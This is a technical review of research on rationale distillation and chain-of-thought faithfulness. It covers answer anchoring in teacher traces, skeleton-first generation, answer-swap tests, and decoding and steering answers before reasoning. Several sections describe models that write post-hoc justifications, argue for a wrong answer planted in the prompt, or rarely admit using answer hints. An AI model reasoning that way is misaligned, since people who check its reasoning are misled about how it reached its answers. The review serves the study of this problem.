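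Entropy measures how certain a model is, but not which option it favors. If showing the answer changed the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the model's choice would reverse but entropy would not drop. Peng and colleagues therefore also computed two measures that detect a reversal, one of them the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Both gave the same broad pattern as the results below.

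Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how far the trace makes the answer predictable:

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(a \mid q, r) - \ell(a \mid q)}{-\ell(a \mid q)}$$

ℓ is the average base-2 log-probability of the answer's tokens. If a one-token answer has probability 0.25 from the question alone, ℓ is −2. If the trace raises the probability to 0.5, ℓ becomes −1, and the score is 1/2. A trace that made the answer certain would score 1, and one that made it less probable counts as 0.

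### Telling the generator to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to forbid the generator to give the answer away. Peng and colleagues' suppression prompt bans any hint of the solution in the explanation, and repeats the ban three times. A stronger version threatens punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". The table compares both with a neutral prompt and with the skeleton method:

| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
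|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Peng and colleagues rescaled each measure so that traces written without the answer score 0 and the median of the four methods is 50, so these scores are not percentages. On the original scale, the suppression prompt raised trajectory anchoring from 0.315 to 0.347, while traces written without the answer averaged 0.023. The probabilistic scores were all small. A neutral trace removed 5.8% of the model's uncertainty about the response, and a skeleton trace removed 4.6%.

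The suppression prompt thus removed a few of the answer's words, but knowing the answer helped more in predicting the remaining words than it had before. A generator that avoids "eggs" can still write "consider where each ingredient comes from", a step it chose because of the answer. Avoiding the plain word may also make the trace harder to predict for a model without the answer. That would widen the gap in predictability with and without the answer, even if the generator relied on the answer no more than before.

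Peng and colleagues prefer an explanation from psychology called ironic process theory. People who try not to think of a white bear have to keep checking whether they are thinking of one, which keeps the bear in mind. A model that must not reveal the answer would similarly have to keep track of it at every step.

Peng and colleagues have limited evidence for this. In the appendix, they call it a hypothesis and list three predictions that they left for future work, one being that suppression makes the model attend more to the answer's tokens. With Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. An earlier version of the paper used another entropy measure, which also seemed to show an increase. When they reran it with a proper baseline, the suppression prompt scored 10.65, below the neutral prompt's 10.88. They dropped that measure, partly because it depended heavily on the length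 of the trace. The new measure is better designed, but the evidence for the effect now comes mostly from one measure and one small model.

Two other studies tested the white bear idea more directly. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. In most models, the word was more probable after the instruction than after the longest filler text, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no increase. But any recent mention of a word tends to make it more probable, and the control prompts left out the whole instruction, so it's unclear whether the increase came from the ban or just from mentioning the word.

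Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, did separate them. They asked models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, to write descriptions that included a concept or avoided it, or gave no instruction about it, and trained simple classifiers to detect the concept in the models' internal activations. A banned concept was much easier to detect than one the prompt never mentioned, even though the models kept the word out of their text. The concept was generally easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, and only some attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, responded more strongly to the ban.

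The right baseline for a prompt that bans a shown answer is one that only mentions it, because the neutral prompt also contains the answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati's results support the idea that a hidden answer stays active inside the model, but not that hiding it generally makes it more active.

Lee and colleagues' derive-first instruction also delays the answer, but it specifies what the generator should do instead, so the failure of these prohibitions is no reason to avoid it.

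### Writing a skeleton first

Peng and colleagues' own method has two stages, and the answer stays in the prompt during both. The generator first writes a skeleton of 6 to 12 numbered lines. Each line has one of eight tags (planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation, summary, backtracking, reflection or branching), a rating of high or low importance, and a short description of the operation. The description must not contain the result, so "calculate the ratio" is allowed but "calculate 0.5" is not.

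For the omelette question, a skeleton could look like this:

1. PLAN, low: Identify the diet and the dish.
2. RETR, high: Recall what the diet excludes.
3. RETR, low: List the main ingredients of the dish.
4. INFR, high: Compare the ingredients with the exclusions.
5. EVAL, high: Check whether the question means the ordinary version of the dish.
6. SUMM, low: State what the comparison implies.

In the second stage, the generator writes one paragraph of reasoning for each line. For line 4, it might write that eggs and cheese come from animals, so the diet excludes both. The skeleton does not reveal that the answer is "no", since the same six lines would also work for a fruit salad, where the answer is "yes".

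Peng and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the skeleton can reveal. One of eight tags carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so *n* lines carry at most 3*n* bits, plus whatever leaks through the descriptions and the number of lines. Six tags can carry at most 18 bits, which is very little for a response of several hundred words. But a yes/no answer is only one bit, so the limit doesn't prevent the tags from revealing a short gold answer. It also doesn't cover the second stage, in which the generator can still copy from the answer.

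The skeleton lowered all three scores in the table. It also raised the share of traces that scored below 50 on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring from 38.0% to 54.8%. Peng and colleagues call these traces authentic reasoning. The skeleton traces were only about 23 tokens shorter than the neutral ones, too little to explain the change. A language model classified 98.9% of the skeleton traces as addressing the same request and taking the same position as the response, compared with 99.6% of the neutral traces.

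Prompted models sometimes omit tags or put results into the skeleton, so Peng and colleagues also built a distilled version. Qwen3-Max wrote reasoning traces, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct divided them into tagged steps. The researchers then trained Qwen3-235B-Instruct on these examples and used it to write 100,000 new skeletons and traces for the student models. The printed formulas for training the students include the response as an input, although the students don't receive it during testing. The formulas may be incomplete, so it would help to check the code before copying the method.

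Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged traces for 500 examples. They first saw only the question and the trace, and scored how well the trace stood on its own as a derivation. They then saw the response as well, and scored how much the response seemed to drive the trace.

| Traces | Derivation, Claude | Derivation, GPT | Dependence, Claude | Dependence, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
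| Neutral | 4.38 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 4.48 |
| Hide the answer | 4.44 | 3.69 | 3.59 | 4.38 |
| Skeleton, prompted | 4.62 | 4.11 | 3.45 | 4.16 |
| Skeleton, distilled | 4.74 | 4.41 | 2.70 | 3.04 |

Both judges clearly preferred the distilled version, but they did not confirm the ironic effect. Claude scored suppression slightly worse on dependence than the neutral prompt, and GPT scored it slightly better. The standard error of each difference, calculated from the published variances, is about 0.07, so both could be due to chance. The judges also saw only the text. One distilled trace opens with "I need to recall the previous context", which reads like a derivation whether or not the answer guided it.

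### What the students learned

In the main training experiment, each method produced traces for 100,000 requests. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B after training on these traces. ArenaHard consists of difficult user requests, and MultiChallenge consists of multi-turn conversations. A language model grades the replies in both.

| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
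|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide the answer, with threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton, prompted | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, distilled | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The distilled skeletons raised the ArenaHard score by 8.7 points over neutral traces. The other three students gained 3.8 to 9.1 points. Some of the gain could come from Qwen3-Max's reasoning, which the distilled version learned from and the neutral one did not. But the skeleton itself also seems to matter, because the ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2 when the generator alternated between skeleton lines and reasoning instead of finishing the skeleton first.

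The mathematics results are much less encouraging. Training on neutral traces cut the AIME score from 70.0 to 33.3, and the distilled skeletons recovered only 10.9 of those 36.7 points. For mathematics, leaving the model untrained would be better than training it on any of these traces.

Trajectory anchoring does not predict the students' scores well either. Suppression raised anchoring, yet students trained on the plain suppression traces beat those trained on neutral traces in 11 of 12 comparisons on ArenaHard, EQ-Bench and IFEval. All four students did worse on MultiChallenge, the only consistent harm from suppression.

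Peng and colleagues compared answer-shown and answer-blind traces only on ArenaHard, with 16,000 requests. Ordinary answer-blind traces scored 45.2, and the best of three scored 46.7. Neutral answer-shown traces scored 44.0, prompted skeletons 48.2 and distilled skeletons 55.1. With another teacher, Kimi2.5, prompted skeletons scored 39.6, barely above the best of three at 39.2, and distilled skeletons scored 44.0. For open-ended requests that already have good responses, the distilled method seems worth the extra work, but the prompted method may be no better than sampling three times without the answer.

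### Why GPQA fell here but showed no penalty before

On GPQA-Diamond, Peng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's score fell from 58.1 to 49.5 after training on neutral answer-shown traces, whereas Lee and colleagues found no penalty on the same test. The two papers use different baselines. Peng and colleagues compare a trained model with an untrained one, so the 8.6-point drop includes any harm from the training itself. Lee and colleagues compare two trained students, which cancels out that harm and isolates the effect of showing the answer.

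Lee and colleagues' untrained model scored 41.9. Both of their students scored lower, the answer-blind one by 4.3 points and the answer-conditioned one by 1.7, but with 198 questions, differences this small are within the noise. Their training was also far lighter. One pass over 935 traces updates the model about 20 times, while four passes over 100,000 traces update it up to about 1,560 times. Longer training on chat requests gives a model more opportunity to lose skills that the requests don't use.

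The same model scored 58.1 and 41.9 before training, so the test conditions must have differed, and scores can be compared only within each paper. Training an answer-blind student on the same 100,000 requests would show how much of the 8.6 points comes from the visible answer. The distilled student's score of 56.6 suggests that the kind of trace matters, but its traces also came from a different teacher.

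### An explanation for a reader or a derivation for a student

Contrastive decoding is designed to increase what probabilistic anchoring measures as a defect. When the comparison answer is empty, Wang and colleagues' contrast rewards a rise in the gold answer's log-probability. Dividing that rise by the number of tokens in the answer gives the numerator of probabilistic anchoring. The sentence about bending down that raised the probability of "no" from 0.6 to 0.9 is therefore a good rationale by the standard of contrastive decoding, but its probabilistic anchoring is 0.79, close to the maximum.

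The conflict also exists at the level of single tokens. Contrastive decoding adds a log-ratio to each token's score. The average of this log-ratio over the tokens the model would sample when shown the answer is a KL divergence of the kind that Peng and colleagues use as a sign of dependence.

The right explanation depends on who will use it. Suppose the question is whether 391 is prime, and the gold answer is no. For a reader who has the answer, "391 = 17 × 23" is an excellent explanation, since one multiplication confirms it. A student who has to find the answer doesn't yet know that such a factorization exists, so the student needs to see someone try 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 without success before reaching 17.

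Both texts make "no" certain for anyone who can do the arithmetic, so probabilistic anchoring can't tell them apart. A student's derivation shouldn't score low on it either, because a derivation that leaves the answer in doubt is unfinished. Peng and colleagues accept that valid reasoning makes the answer somewhat more predictable. Their concern makes most sense for long responses, where a sound plan leaves the wording open and a trace that makes the wording predictable probably contains copied text. In the prime number example, the answer makes the first step much easier to predict in the short explanation than in the search. Trajectory anchoring is meant to detect this difference.

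Contrastive decoding therefore suits writing explanations for readers, as long as a separate check catches label leakage. But it favours the wrong steps for a student in mathematics or programming.

Short commonsense rationales fall in between. A student can work out from the question alone that picking strawberries means bending down, so the same sentence can be both an explanation and a derivation. Lowering probabilistic anchoring for its own sake would do harm here, because a rationale that doesn't support the answer, such as "The back is not a fruit", probably scores close to zero, the best possible score. It would make more sense to keep the rationales that raise the probability of the gold answer and, among those, prefer the ones with low trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues didn't test that combination, and their measures would first need to be tried on one-word answers.

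## Checking that the justification bears on the model's own answer

Peng and colleagues measured how much a trace depends on an answer in the prompt. A student model has no answer in its prompt, so it matters instead whether its answer depends on its rationale. A student can learn to write good rationales and still choose its answers without using them. Human ratings won't reveal this, because a model can write a good explanation for an answer it would never have chosen.

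### Explaining an answer the model did not choose

On most qualities, raters scored GPT-3's explanations of gold answers about the same whether or not the model had answered the question correctly itself. To get the model's own answers, Wiegreffe and colleagues removed the word "why?" and the worked explanations from their prompts. The table shows the approximate share of "yes" votes for the greedy explanations in each group, converted from rounded means as before.

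| Quality | Commonsense, right | Commonsense, wrong | Pairs, right | Pairs, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | 50% | 65% | 45% | 60% |
| Supports the answer | 85% | 65% | 40% | 55% |
| Acceptable | 75% | 75% | 45% | 55% |

The 20-point gap in support on the commonsense questions overstates the difference between the questions GPT-3 got right and those it got wrong. Raters judged support only when they had found new information, which they did more often in explanations for the questions it got wrong. Multiplying the first two rows gives about 42% for both groups, so explanations with new and relevant information were about equally common.

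Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiment shows that a reader can't tell from an explanation's quality whether GPT-3 would have given the answer being explained. They conclude that GPT-3's explanations are not faithful enough for real-world use, but the experiment doesn't support that broader claim. GPT-3 chose answers and wrote explanations in separate tasks, so no explanation could have affected an answer.

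Higher accuracy does not prove that a model uses its explanations either. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 models to state the final answer immediately and then justify it, so the justification could not have affected the answer. Yet the models scored higher with this instruction than with a plain request for the answer in 84.62% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, went from 19.8% to 28.7% on the AMC 8, a mathematics contest for younger students. The gain must come from the instruction, since a program can stop the model right after the answer without losing the gain.

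### Putting a wrong answer in the prompt

*One Student, Many Teachers* tests whether a teacher derives its answer or argues for the one in its prompt. The researchers replaced the gold answer in the teacher's prompt with a random wrong option, generated a full trace by greedy decoding, and counted how often the trace ended in the wrong option. They compared this teacher with one that never sees an answer to the question it is working on and instead has a learned prompt, which is a set of trained vectors placed before the question.

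| Teacher | Science, ended in the wrong option | Science, chance | Biology, ended in the wrong option | Biology, chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the prompt | 59.1% | 13.3% | 62.5% | 14.0% |
| Learned prompt | 15.9% | 15.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

The chance rate is how often a teacher would pick that particular wrong option by an ordinary mistake. If mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, it is (1 − *a*)/(*C* − 1) for a teacher with accuracy *a* and *C* options. The teacher with the learned prompt gets 52.7% of the science questions right, so with three wrong options its chance rate is 47.3%/3, or 15.8%.

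In science, the teacher with an answer in its prompt ended with the wrong option about four times as often as the other teacher, and in biology about five times as often. The other teacher is never given the wrong answer, so its rate has to be close to chance, and the difference does not show that it is better at resisting wrong answers.

The first teacher's rate is the meaningful result. It comes from only 44 science and 40 biology questions, but it is too far above chance to be an accident. The table's chance rate of 13.3% assumes that this teacher gets about 60% of the science questions right, but the same model gets 29.3% right without an answer in its prompt. Using the lower accuracy raises the chance rate to 23.6%, and the teacher's 59.1% is still more than twice that.

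However, a model that scores 29.3% on four-option questions does hardly better than guessing. For most of these questions it had no well-founded answer of its own, so relying on the one in the prompt was sensible. The test would be more informative if it used only questions that the model answers correctly without help. It also doesn't take the reasoning into account, so a trace that argues for the right option and switches in its last line counts the same as one that argues for the wrong option throughout.

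The teacher's training data can still contain the answer even when its prompt does not. The rationales in the biology dataset only named the correct option, and students whose teachers had learned from such data only restated the answer. The researchers therefore had a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, write new rationales from the questions and their gold answers. The learned prompt for biology was trained on these new rationales. If that training encouraged reasoning backwards from the answer, this test would not detect it.

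### Finding the answer before the reasoning starts

A model may also settle on an answer of its own before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked for such answers in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The models answered yes/no questions of four kinds:

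- Does a sentence contain an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
- Does a statement about the order of three objects follow from a description?
- Is an action socially acceptable?
- Is a sentence about sport plausible, such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up"?

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". For 500 training questions per task, Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the final colon, before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

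$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The result is a direction that points from "no" towards "yes". A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its activations and **w**, which is high if they point the same way. AUC measures how well the scores separate the two answers. It is the probability that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

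They also tested how much the models' answers depended on their written reasoning. For 50 correct responses per model and task, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In a second test, they had GPT-5 make small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, reasoning reversed |
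|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social norms | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest for logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6% on that task, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms.

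An answer can be predictable before the model has chosen it. For example, a question about an iPhone in 1945 contains an obvious clue, and sound reasoning would normally lead to the answer it suggests. When Cox and colleagues looked up which words the directions correspond to, they tended to find general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels. The model may have an early signal that something is wrong with the sentence, which usually determines the answer.

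The last two columns show why removing the reasoning is not a sufficient test of faithfulness. On anachronisms, the models almost always gave the same answer without their reasoning, but they changed it in 52% to 78% of cases when the reasoning pointed the other way. A test that only removed the reasoning would have missed most of this influence. Results from one task also don't carry over to another. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023), which cut reasoning short or added mistakes to it, also found that models relied on it heavily for some tasks and not at all for others.

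### Changing the answer from inside the model

To test whether the direction affects the answer or only predicts it, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations while the model wrote its response:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha \mathbf{w}$$

Here **x**ₜ is the activation at token *t*, and α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α pushes it towards "no". The researchers started with questions the model had answered correctly and pushed the model towards the wrong answer, increasing the strength in steps of 2 until it reached 20 or the output became unreadable.

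This changed the answer in more than half of the cases. However, a large enough push in any direction can damage a model until it picks between the two answers at random, which would change about half of its answers. With random directions of the same length, the share of changed answers leveled off at about 50%. The "yes"–"no" direction changed more answers than random ones for every model and task. The difference was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random pushes disturbed these larger models less.

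The altered responses contain two kinds of bad reasoning. In the first, the conclusion follows from a false premise. In one puzzle, for example, Mya finished a golf tournament below Ada, and Mel finished above Ada. A model pushed towards agreeing that Ada came first wrote that "Mel finished above Ada" means that Ada finished above Mel. In the second kind, the premises are true but the conclusion contradicts them, as when a model correctly repeated that limes are the cheapest fruit and then called the statement that limes are the cheapest implausible.

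Cox and colleagues argue that the first kind shows intact reasoning, since a badly damaged model could not choose a false premise that fits the answer it is heading for. But many responses were worse than that. GPT-5-mini sorted a sample of 200 altered responses:

| Premises | Conclusion | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false | Follows | 47 |
| All true | Does not follow | 40 |
| At least one false | Does not follow | 108 |
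| All true | Follows | 5 |

The last group should be empty, because sound reasoning cannot lead to a wrong answer. It was not empty, so GPT-5-mini made at least a few mistakes. When it sorted the responses again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label. More than half of the sample had both faults, and this group's share generally grew with the strength of the push, as expected if strong pushes damage reasoning. The argument that reasoning stays intact is therefore more convincing for weak pushes than for strong ones.

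Cox and colleagues also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so the push may have changed the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. This could explain the limes example, but not the golfers example, where the reasoning changed too. Stopping the push just before the final answer would separate the two effects.

The same faults appear in ordinary rationales from Wang and colleagues' teacher model. The strawberry rationale draws an unsupported conclusion from true premises, and the Sam Harris rationale has both faults. Wang and colleagues fixed the answer in the prompt, while the other experiment pushed the model towards an answer through its activations. The similarity suggests that these faults are common when a model has to reach a given answer without a good reason for it, but the mechanisms may differ.

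*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* (2026) extends the finding to questions with several options. Around the end of each option's text in the prompt, models from three families kept a record of how correct that option seemed. Changing that record made the models write reasoning in support of the option the record now rated highest. The effect was weaker for questions that require step-by-step mathematics, which fits Cox and colleagues' result for logical deduction.

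### Reasoning models

Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its answer was much harder to predict before the reasoning, except on anachronisms, where AUC was still above 0.9. Pushing along the direction changed barely more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. They suggest that the model mostly works out its answer in its written reasoning. The method may also be too weak for this model, and results from one model are not enough to tell.

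Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) that, on commonsense and analytical questions, models that had learned to reason from another model's traces relied heavily on their own traces. Instruction-tuned models and other reasoning models often used theirs only to justify an answer. It seems that a student trained on long traces can come to depend on the traces it writes, although the study compared existing models that also differ in other ways.

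Searching the text for admissions won't reliably detect this kind of unfaithfulness. Cox and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation that put hints about the answer into benchmark questions. In less than 20% of the samples, the models revealed that they had used a hint.

### Counterfactual training

Wang and colleagues tried to make their student models use their rationales. A student can often guess an answer from patterns in the question, such as a word that usually goes with "no" in the training data. If it does, it has no need of the rationale it has just written. Their remedy is to train it on the same question with a rationale for a wrong answer:

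1. The teacher receives the question with a wrong answer in place of the gold one, and writes a rationale *r′* for the wrong answer *a′* by contrastive decoding.
2. The student receives the question and *r′*, and learns to give *a′*.
3. The student also trains as usual on the question, the rationale for the gold answer and the gold answer.

For the strawberry question, the teacher might argue for "yes" by writing that picking fruit is gentle exercise and that gentle exercise relieves back pain. After reading this, the student should answer "yes". The loss for this second kind of example is:

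$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_{t_i \in a'} \log P(t_i \mid q, r', t_{<i})$$

The sum covers only the tokens of the wrong answer, so the student learns what to conclude from a misleading rationale but not how to write one. The total loss adds this term to the ordinary loss, which covers both the rationale and the answer.

A student that ignores the rationale and guesses the answer can no longer reach a low loss. Suppose it gives the gold answer of a yes/no question a probability *p*. It is trained on one example with each answer, so its loss on the two answers is −ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*). This loss is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 1.39. A student that follows the rationales can bring the loss close to zero.

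Wang and colleagues add a keyword, [Factual] or [Counterfactual], at the start of both the student's input and its output, so that the student isn't confused about the task. On yes/no questions, this lets the student ignore the rationale again. It can guess the gold answer from the question, reverse it whenever it sees [Counterfactual], and still bring the loss close to zero. This doesn't work with five options, because the student still has to find out which of the four wrong answers the rationale supports. Anyone who trains on yes/no data could try leaving the keyword out, or using it only to mark whether the student has to write the rationale or read one.

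The method also works only if the teacher argues for the answer in its prompt, even when that answer is wrong. The answer-swap test counts this behaviour as a fault.

Sin and colleagues trained models in the opposite direction, to write a justification after seeing the question and the answer, and computed the loss only on the justification. This improved accuracy over direct answering in 91.11% of the combinations they tested, even though the models still answered before writing a justification. Training on justifications can therefore improve a model's answers without making them depend on the justifications, so we can't judge a student's faithfulness from its accuracy.

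### Did the students use their rationales?

Wang and colleagues first measured faithfulness with a simulator that had to predict the student's own answers instead of the gold answers. Students trained on rationales from contrastive decoding generally had a higher simulator gain than students trained on other rationales, and counterfactual training raised the gain further. The results are averages over five training runs. All the students had similar accuracy, though the one trained on human rationales was slightly more accurate.

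But a simulator's predictions don't show whether the answer or the rationale came first. If a student settles on "no" and then writes a rationale that ends in "no", the simulator will predict the answer correctly even though the rationale had no influence on it. The gain therefore shows only that the rationale and the answer agree. Testing whether the answer depends on the rationale requires changing the rationale and checking whether the answer changes too.

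Wang and colleagues replaced half of each rationale's tokens with random ones on CommonsenseQA and CREAK, the set of true/false claims. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy dropped only 1.1 points for the student trained on human rationales. It fell further for students trained on rationales from contrastive decoding than for those trained on greedily decoded ones, and further still after counterfactual training. The same pattern held on CREAK, so the students with larger drops had probably not relied only on the keyword shortcut.

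A drop in accuracy can understate how many answers changed. If random tokens turn ten right answers in a hundred into wrong ones and nine wrong answers into right ones, accuracy falls by one point although 19 answers have changed. It's better to count changed answers. Random tokens are also unlike anything in the training data, so a student may answer worse because the input is garbled, even if it wasn't using the justification.

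In the reverse test, Wang and colleagues replaced each student's rationale with a better one. For most students, the teacher had written this replacement with the gold answer in its prompt. Accuracy rose more for students trained on rationales from contrastive decoding, and counterfactual training increased the gain again. The student trained on human rationales received human ones and gained less. Wang and colleagues see this as a practical benefit of faithfulness, because correcting a faithful student's rationale can also correct its answer.

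Label leakage complicates this result. The teacher's rationales often end with the answer, so a student can copy it. Counterfactual training may even encourage copying, since the rationales for wrong answers probably end the same way. A student that uses only the last sentence still depends on its rationale, but correcting an earlier fact would not change its answer.

A stricter test would combine these ideas. For each question, it would take a rationale for a particular wrong answer, delete the sentence that states the answer, and count how often the student switches to that answer. The text would stay fluent, the student would have no stated answer to copy, and random confusion on a five-option question would rarely lead to the intended option. Running the same test with only the deleted sentence would show how much of the effect comes from copying.

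### Larger students

Wang and colleagues also trained students of different sizes. Larger students were more accurate but had a lower simulator gain. The researchers attribute the lower gain to the larger models' greater knowledge, which lets them answer without the rationale. Their method still produced higher gains than the alternatives at each size.

The simulator may exaggerate the loss of faithfulness. Suppose it predicts 60% of a small student's answers from the questions alone and 70% of a large student's, because the large student makes fewer odd mistakes. If the rationales raise both figures to 90%, the gain is 30 points for the small student and only 20 for the large one, even if both use their rationales in the same way. Changing the rationales of students of several sizes would avoid this problem.

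The explanation is still plausible, since Cox and colleagues also found that the answer was most predictable where a model could do well without reasoning. A test on a small trial model may therefore make a larger student look more faithful than it is. Counterfactual training is relatively easy to add, but it needs a second set of rationales from the teacher and more training for the student. It is worth doing when people will read the student's rationales to check its answers, or correct the rationales to change its answers. Wang and colleagues' results give no reason to use it when only accurate answers are needed.
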